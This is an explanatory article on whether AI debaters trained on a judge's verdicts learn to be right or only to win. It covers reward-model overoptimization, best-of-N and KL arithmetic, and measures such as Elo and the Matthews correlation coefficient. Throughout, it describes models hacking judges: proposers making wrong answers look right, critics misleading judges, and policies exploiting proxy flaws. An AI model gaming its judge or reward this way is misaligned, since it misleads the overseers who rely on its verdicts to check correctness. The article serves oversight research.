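# Goodhart curves for debate judges: does winning more debates come apart from being right?

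## Debate, judges and the risk of optimizing for the verdict

The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a language model argue about an answer, a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner, and training makes each copy more likely to do whatever won. The method is useful only if the winning answers tend to be right. But judges make mistakes, and a model trained on their verdicts can learn which mistakes they make as well as learning the subject.

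A Goodhart curve can show whether a model has learned to be right or to win the judge's verdict. It plots a proxy score and a gold score against optimization pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed the model. Here the proxy score is the judge's verdict, or the win rate that follows from it, and the gold score is whether the answers are correct. If the proxy score keeps rising and the gold score does not, the model is winning for some reason other than being right.

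### The 2018 proposal

Training from human feedback works as long as a person can look at an output and tell whether it is good. Irving and colleagues proposed a debate game for harder cases, such as a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Two players see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks whoever gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each player tries to maximize its chance of winning.

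Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Instead of listing all the merits of each place, the debaters focus on one point of disagreement until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving and colleagues support this intuition with an analogy from complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest (polynomial-time) computing power can decide any problem in the class PSPACE. The same judge checking a single answer without a debate can decide only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

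*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on training debaters to solve mathematics problems, says many people in the field have missed that debate is a training procedure. The model improves by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. When someone later uses the model, it doesn't need to debate, and the user gets only the opening answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent against an equally capable opponent who wins by finding a flaw in it. If the claim holds, one can hope that honest play is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

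Irving and colleagues tested the claim in one small experiment. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the players took turns revealing. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When both players searched for strong moves, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the classifier's errors on random pixels had been more scattered. Strong play therefore exploited weaknesses particular to this judge, even though the honest player usually won.

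The 2018 paper describes how the scheme could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a sound rebuttal may not change their minds. A judge may also accept a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. The paper acknowledges that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but notes that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, raised the question of whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

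Some direct evidence now shows that human judges make errors debaters could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon and padding moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, and that side was wrong as often as it was right. The experimenters used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure is not an estimate for a typical debate. However, training debaters to win involves roughly the same kind of selection, since it also favours whatever sways the judge.

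### Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a car dealer notices that staff who sell more cars bring in more profit, and starts paying staff by the number of cars sold. They then sell more cars, but some at a loss, so the number sold is no longer a fair guide to profit.

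In debate training, the verdict is the proxy, like cars sold, and correctness is the goal, like profit. A judge can be reliable on the arguments that models produce today and still be a poor training target, because training changes which arguments the models produce. Judge hacking is winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's errors, without being right.

### How training applies pressure

In reinforcement learning from a judge's verdict, the model attempts a question several times, the judge scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This process repeats many times and needs so many verdicts that the judge is usually another language model. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked their judge for eight separate votes on each exchange. If six went to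 the player defending the solution, that player received a reward of 0.75 and its opponent 0.25, whether or not the solution was correct.

Most such experiments use a frozen judge, one that stays the same while the debaters change. Irving and colleagues explained in 2018 that training the judge alongside the debaters would require knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. But a frozen judge keeps any systematic errors throughout training, so the debaters can learn to exploit them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They propose that an opponent who points out the flaws could do this. The main purpose of a Goodhart curve for debate is to test whether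 that works.

Best-of-N sampling is an easier way to apply optimization pressure because it requires no training. The experimenter draws N outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one the judge scores highest, so raising N increases the pressure. The method is also easy to analyse, but it can only select from outputs the model would already have produced. Reinforcement learning can move a model in small steps towards behaviour it would almost never have shown at the start, including ways of fooling the judge that no reasonable number of samples would reveal.

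To compare amounts of pressure, researchers often use KL divergence, a measure of how far an optimized policy (the model's probabilities over possible outputs) has moved from its starting policy. Its unit here is the nat, which comes from natural logarithms. The easiest case to picture is a filter. If optimization comes down to keeping only outputs of a kind that the starting model produced one time in a hundred, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-N has an exact formula:

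KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Ten samples therefore give about 1.4 nats of divergence, 64 give 3.2, and around 60,000 are needed to reach 10. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, so a best-of-10 experiment on debate applies fairly little optimization pressure. This comparison is rough, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found.

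### Who chooses the answer

Debate experiments come in two kinds. In an assigned-answer debate, the experimenter tells each player which answer to defend, so one player is usually defending a false answer. In an open-proposal debate, a proposer chooses an answer and argues for it, and a critic attacks it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds on two-option questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In their open-proposal debates, the critic automatically received the option the proposer had not picked. In more recent experiments, the proposer writes a full solution to a problem and the critic looks for faults in it.

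Irving and colleagues wanted players to choose their answers freely, partly to avoid training a model to deceive. In their own digit experiment, however, they assigned one player to lie. This was sensible because if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy and a well-trained player should find it. Assigning answers is therefore a good way to test whether truth has an advantage with a given judge. It is much less useful for testing whether training improves a model's own answers, because the model never chooses one.

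Open proposals address that second question, but with a fixed critic role they also depart from the original design. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is correct. It therefore has a standing incentive to mislead the judge, which the 2018 design was meant to avoid. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they mostly do not mind if it lies, because they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. That seems fair as long as the critic's lies do not corrupt the proposer's training signal.

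Two reference points help interpret the results. The first is the single-player baseline, in which one model optimizes against the judge without an opponent. Several papers call this consultancy, though the word can also mean a setup in which a model must argue for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The second is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the judge with an automatic check of the final answer, so the model trains directly on correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. RLVR serves as an approximate ceiling for what a judge's verdicts could achieve, and researchers generally expect the single-player baseline to be near the floor.

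### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Much of the early work on debate had off-the-shelf models argue and measured how often the judge reached the right verdict. That figure is useful, but it describes only the starting point of training. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study, the theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged. They add that their results, all from untrained debaters, give little evidence about debate as a training method. Developers have also already trained off-the-shelf models to be honest, so these models may not lie as well as they could when an experimenter asks them to. Training them to win the verdict could remove that limitation.

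A single accuracy figure can hide how a judge will perform once a model is trained against it. In a hypothetical case, two judges each get 80 out of 100 verdicts right on ordinary debates. The first judge's errors are random, while the second errs only when a wrong answer comes in a confident, textbook tone, which untrained models use occasionally. A test on untrained models cannot tell the judges apart. After a few hundred training steps, a proposer facing the second judge may use that tone every time, and the judge would then accept nearly all of its wrong answers. A proposer facing the first judge has no such trick to learn. To tell the judges apart, the experimenter has to keep measuring accuracy while increasing the optimization pressure.

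The result could take broadly three shapes. In the best case, the proxy and gold scores rise together, and the model wins more because it is right more often. In the second, the gold score levels off while the proxy keeps rising, so further training only makes the model more persuasive and the win rate increasingly overstates its accuracy. In the worst case, the gold score peaks and then falls, so continued training makes the model worse at the task while its results appear to improve. Gao and colleagues measured this last pattern when they optimized language models against learned reward models. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes the corresponding fear for debate, that on hard-to-verify questions models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

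These shapes are easy to confuse if the experiment covers only a narrow range of optimization pressure. A curve that peaks and then falls looks like a healthy joint rise until the experiment reaches the peak, and an apparent plateau may be a peak before a fall. We can therefore only guess how far a good result under light pressure extends to stronger pressure.

Plotting any of these curves requires ground truth, which the experimenter has to keep out of training. If correct answers leak into the reward, the experiment becomes a version of RLVR and no longer tests the judge. Without correct answers, the experimenter can plot only the proxy and can't tell a model that is hacking the judge from one that is learning. Mathematics problems are popular because a program can check the final answer. Kenton and colleagues used their answer key only for evaluation (apart from the RLVR comparison), reasoning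 that anyone who had such a key for a real task would simply train on it.

This is a problem because the tasks that most need debate, such as open-ended research, have no answer key. It also affects how to read a reported peak. An experimenter who quotes the highest accuracy in a training run has used the labels to find it. A developer without labels would not know when to stop, and could train past the best version of the model. For that developer, a gold score that stays high under continued training is more useful than a slightly higher peak.

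## The reward-model study that supplies the method

Plotting a Goodhart curve requires a gold score for the outputs at every level of optimization pressure. Using human preference as the gold score is expensive, because people must make many comparisons before small differences show up. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a model instead of people. They studied chatbots trained from human feedback rather than debate, but debate researchers have to adapt their design.

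### A model in place of the human

In ordinary training from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, which predicts how much people would like a response. The developers then optimize another model, the policy, to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and it makes mistakes.

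Gao and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model, InstructGPT, and treated its score as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time. From then on, they used the gold model only to measure the result.

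They applied pressure through best-of-N sampling, first up to N = 1,000 and later up to 60,000, and through reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, so a positive gold score is an improvement on that policy.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy's top choice was the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, the top choice was a rambling sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top choice was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the curves become smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also has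 limits, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the average gold score R:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose when they had data only up to N = 1,000, went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

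The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-N, R = αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The gold score therefore peaks at

d = α/(2β)

and its height there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the paper's own formula that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d, with slope α − β ln d − β. This is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

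d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

We can place a best-of-N experiment on its curve by calculating its KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose that a fraction F of the starting policy's outputs score below a particular output. Picking the best of N makes that output N·F^(N−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. Since ln F averages −1/N over these outputs, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

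The table applies the formula to four values of N. The last column uses invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, to show the shape of such a curve.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold score (invented coefficients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

With these coefficients, the score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. An experimenter who stopped at N = 20 would see a clear rise and no sign of a peak. Even at 60,000 samples, the score is only 7% below its peak, and erasing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Best-of-N is therefore a poor way to look for a collapse, although it can reveal the beginning of one.

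For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, which are also invented values. The gain peaks at 1.08 when d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to 20 nats. It disappears at around 148 nats. Training can go that far. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a reproduction with open models by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), most runs stayed below 150 nats but some went beyond.

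Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-N formula, which researchers usually quote as exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the N samples, which is normally true of long texts. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula would therefore overstate the optimization pressure in an experiment that samples bare yes-or-no answers.

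### What moved the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A small change in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.08 to 1.48.

More training data for the proxy also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance, and larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to improve on that. Training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

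The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain. Because they compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence that more capable policies exploit a fixed proxy's errors no more than weaker ones do.

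They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Developers often use one to guard against overoptimization, which means pushing the proxy so far that the gold score suffers. In these runs the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a large enough penalty did prevent the decline, but performance was significantly lower, as one would also expect from stopping too early. They had more success using the lowest score from five proxies as the reward. Best-of-N then showed no decline, even after they had mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

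*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a theoretical reason not to rely on the KL penalty. It proves that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no better than the starting model. This result does not carry over to debate verdicts between 0 and 1, because their errors are bounded, but a debater could still win nearly every verdict while being wrong.

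### Comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-N because each update builds on the previous one. Its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-N's grows only with the logarithm of N. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning may have no effect on either score. For example, a policy could change its favourite synonyms, which would raise the divergence without changing how well it performs.

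The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning starts with a somewhat larger gap between the scores, then reaches a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. Two debate experiments at 5 nats may likewise have put very different amounts of pressure on their judges, and the proxy score reached is probably a better measure of that pressure.

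### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain a peak in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average.

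The gold score can fall only if the proxy gets worse in some way as optimization proceeds. Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They link this effect mainly to β, and they link the steady loss caused by noise to α. This suggests that random errors in a debate judge make training less efficient, while a systematic weakness can make it harmful.

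A policy might also manipulate its proxy deliberately. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes its GPT-3-series models as too weak to do this and warns that the fitted laws may break down once models can. This seems the biggest reason to be cautious about applying the paper's numbers to debaters, because training rewards them directly for persuading a judge.

Developers can reduce the damage from overoptimization by periodically collecting fresh human labels and retraining the proxy. If the coefficients stay the same in each round, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It does not apply to a frozen debate judge, which is never retrained.

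### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some newer training methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy directly to favour the preferred response in each pair. This leaves no separate proxy to exploit, which might prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

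Performance again rose and then fell. Under the looser constraints it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula. The rise and fall therefore looks more robust than the exact equation for it. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest held up better and, with IPO, hardly declined. In DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy as well, and this result need not conflict with the 2022 finding on policy size.

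Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the responses that nobody compared. Their simplest example has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, both between the first two responses, with opposite results. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two fits the data perfectly, but so does a policy that always gives the third.

### Judges that write their verdicts

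A debate judge is usually a language model that writes a verdict in words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the gold-and-proxy design to judges of this kind, with short stories as the task. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes, used it to label pairs of stories, and trained smaller judges on the labels. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained a policy on each judge's preferences.

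On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But they were usually worse as a source of reward. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold score. Training with a half-finished reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, but the newer results suggest that accuracy on a fixed test is not a safe way to choose a judge for training.

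In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings on the same scale gives the odds that one side beats the other. The proxy and gold ratings are on separate scales, so one should not be subtracted from the other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the gap between a proxy score and the true score changes with the proxy's units, and recommends reporting both scores.

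The ranking of the judges depends on the gold model, which gave verdicts without reasoning and may have favoured judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance.

### How much data a proxy needs

The 2022 study left open how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

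√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Extra optimization is useless once K has passed ln M, and extra data are useless before that.

The reasoning treats optimization as picking the best item from a large collection whose true qualities follow a bell curve. The best of n items exceeds the average by about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so each further gain requires multiplying the size of the collection. M comparisons can cover at most 2M items, which caps the gain no matter how the comparisons are used. When data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

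To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But plain ln M explained 99.0%, and it did very slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The experiment gives strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but much weaker evidence for the square root. They have not yet tested human preferences or actual policy training. Their formula describes the best gain available, so it levels off, whereas the gain in a real run that keeps optimizing may decline.

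### What the method assumes

These studies optimize one policy against a fixed proxy, except in DPO, where the implicit reward model changes along with the policy. With a fixed proxy, a given response to a given prompt gets the same proxy score throughout training, and the horizontal axis can simply be the distance from the starting policy. In debate, the value of an argument also depends on the opponent, which may be learning too.

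The 2022 formulas also assume that the proxy scores each response individually and that the scores can keep rising, but win rates have a ceiling. Beirami and colleagues showed that, by the proxy's own ranking, a best-of-N output beats a fresh sample from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. That limit is already 91% at N = 10, so a flat win rate may mean only that it is near the ceiling.

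Finally, the experimenter must be able to obtain gold scores at will. For their best-of-N curves, Coste and colleagues generated 12.5 million answers, 12,500 to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model. This took about 700 hours of computing on a high-end chip, whereas human judges would have had to read every answer.

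## What to measure when two players share one judge

A debate judge can favour one player only by ruling against the other, so a model's win rate against itself can stay flat while the model learns a great deal. The reward-model plot therefore does not apply directly to debate.

### Why self-play hides progress

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer:

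win rate of A against B = (questions on which the judge picks A's answer) / (all questions debated)

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each match is repeated with the answers swapped and the two results are averaged. An average above one half means player A is more persuasive than player B.

If A and B are copies of the same model, A's average win rate should be one half, because neither has an advantage. This is true whether the model is untrained or has become far more persuasive. In an open-proposal debate the players have different roles, so the win rate can settle at another value, but it is just as hard to interpret. A proposer that wins 60% of its debates throughout training may have learned nothing, or it may have improved at the same pace as its critic.

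The simplest remedy is to keep one opponent fixed, such as the model before training, and test each later version against it. Progress then shows up as a rising win rate. But a win rate can't rise above 100%, and success against one weak opponent may not carry over to stronger ones.

Matches between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, give more information about each player's progress. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer is still learning if its later versions beat the same critic more often, and the critic is still learning if its later versions lose to the same proposer less often. These matches can also reveal cycling, in which each new version beats the last one but loses to an older one.

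Elo ratings, which come from chess, condense many such matches into one number per debater. The predicted chance that debater i beats debater j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/400))

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are their ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Researchers choose the ratings that best fit the observed results. Not every pair has to meet: Khan and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records and needs far fewer matches than a full round-robin.

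The win probability for a given Elo lead depends on the scale. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used a scale of 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead in their results means a 61% chance of winning. Elo also assumes that a single number can describe a debater's skill. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best-fitting ratings are all equal and the formula predicts 50% for every match.

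The definition of a win also varies between papers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, average the judge's confidence in a debater's answer when it defends each side of a question, and count a win if the average is above 50%. If the judge gives the debater's answer 90% on one side and 45% on the other, they would count a single win, while Khan and colleagues would count one win and one loss. Arnesen and colleagues then convert these results into Elo ratings, and report each model's implied chance of beating an average debater as its win rate.

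### Winning with the truth and winning with a falsehood

An experimenter can compute all of these measures without knowing which answer is correct, so they can serve as proxy scores. To find out whether persuasion helps the judge, the experimenter has to use the labels to separate debates a model won defending the correct answer from those it won defending a wrong one.

Before training, a debater might win 70% of its debates against a fixed opponent when it defends the truth and 30% when it defends a falsehood. After training, it might win 85% and 65%. Its average win rate has risen from 50% to 75% because it has become more persuasive in both roles, but the rise alone doesn't show whether the judge will be more accurate when two such debaters meet.

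Khan and colleagues handle this by giving each model two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the predicted judge accuracy is then

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_incorrect − E_correct)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the ratings. If training raises both by the same amount, the model becomes more persuasive, but the judge is right exactly as often as before.

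To apply this to the example, we assume that the fixed opponent is the debater's starting version. If two copies of that version debated, the judge would be right 70% of the time, which is odds of 2.33 to 1 in favour of the truth. Training multiplied the debater's odds of winning by 2.43 when it defended the truth and by 4.33 when it defended a falsehood. When two trained copies debate, the odds in favour of the truth are therefore 2.33 × 2.43 / 4.33, or about 1.31, and the judge is right only 57% of the time. If training had instead raised the two win rates to 95% and 55%, the average win rate would still have been 75%, but judge accuracy would have risen to 87%.

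This calculation depends on Elo's assumptions, so it is safer to have copies of the trained model debate each other and count the judge's correct verdicts. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both measure judge accuracy this way, and measure persuasiveness in matches between different models or checkpoints.

Judge accuracy can also be high because one debater concedes. Khan and colleagues warn that models trained to be honest sometimes do this when they have to defend a false answer, which makes the judge's task trivial. They therefore recommend improving debaters by their Elo rating. Training to win may lower judge accuracy at first just because debaters stop conceding. An experimenter who sees such a drop should read some transcripts before concluding that the debaters have found a flaw in the judge.

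The difference in results between true and false answers may partly reflect what the debater believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. On easy questions those positions are usually true, so true answers appear to have an advantage. That advantage could shrink or reverse on questions the model gets wrong, where a judge most needs help.

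The gold score can also be put on an Elo scale. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair of debate strategies a "Truth Elo" for how well the pair helps the judge find the correct answer. It uses the usual Elo formula, but the pair's opponent is the question, which has its own difficulty rating. This makes it possible to compare pairs that faced different questions, though it requires labels for the correct answers.

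### Three measures for open proposals

When the proposer chooses its own answer, the judge's task is to accept or reject it. There are four possible outcomes, which researchers set out in a confusion matrix:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Judge rejects** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

With T for the total number of proposals, the main measures are:

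- Proposer win rate = (TP + FP) / T
- Judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / T
- Proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / T

Proposer accuracy is the share of proposals that are correct, whether or not the judge accepts them. It is the gold score if a developer intends to use only the proposer's answer after training. Judge accuracy still matters in that case, because the verdicts shape what the proposer learns. Arcadia Alignment also uses proposer accuracy as the gold score in its best-of-N study.

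Judge accuracy is a poor summary of those verdicts when most answers are correct. If 90% of proposals are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and teaches the proposer nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 runs:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if verdicts have no relation to correctness and −1 if every verdict is wrong. They define reward hacking as a decline in this number during training.

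The following invented example has 1,000 proposals, of which 600 are correct. Proposer accuracy is therefore 60% throughout, and only the judge's verdicts change.

| State | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer win rate | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 480 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 60% | 76% | 0.50 |
| After proposer hacking | 570 of 600 | 280 of 400 | 85% | 69% | 0.34 |
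| After critic hacking | 180 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 20% | 56% | 0.31 |

At the start, the judge also rejects 120 correct answers and 280 wrong ones, so the MCC is (480 × 280 − 120 × 120) / √(600 × 600 × 400 × 400), or 120,000 / 240,000. In both hacked states, the numerator falls to 60,000.

Proposer hacking looks like overoptimization of a reward model. The proposer has learned to make its answers look right, and the judge now accepts 70% of the wrong ones. The proxy score has risen by 25 points, though the answers have not improved.

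In critic hacking, by contrast, the critic has learned to mislead the judge by making any answer look wrong, and the judge now rejects 70% of the correct ones. The proposer's win rate falls from 60% to 20%, and someone watching only that rate might conclude that the judge had become stricter or that the proposer was failing. Critic hacking does happen in practice. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic with no word limit soon won almost every debate.

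The proposer's win rate can also fall because the judge is rejecting more wrong answers. If the critic exposed 100 of the 120 wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start, and nothing else changed, the proposer's win rate would fall to 50% while judge accuracy rose to 86%. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs to know how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

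Those two rates also help explain how a proposer can keep improving after a critic has hacked the judge. The hacked judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so being correct raises the proposer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, down from 50 at the start. The judge still favors correct answers, though less strongly, so the proposer's accuracy need not fall when the judge's does.

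MCC also depends on the share of correct answers, though less than judge accuracy does. Suppose the judge still accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, as it did at the start, but the proposer improves until 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct. Judge accuracy rises slightly, to 79%, but MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.35, about the same as after proposer hacking. By Kenton and colleagues' definition this would count as reward hacking, although the judge is no easier to fool and the proposer is much better. A falling MCC is therefore most worrying when proposer accuracy is also flat or falling.

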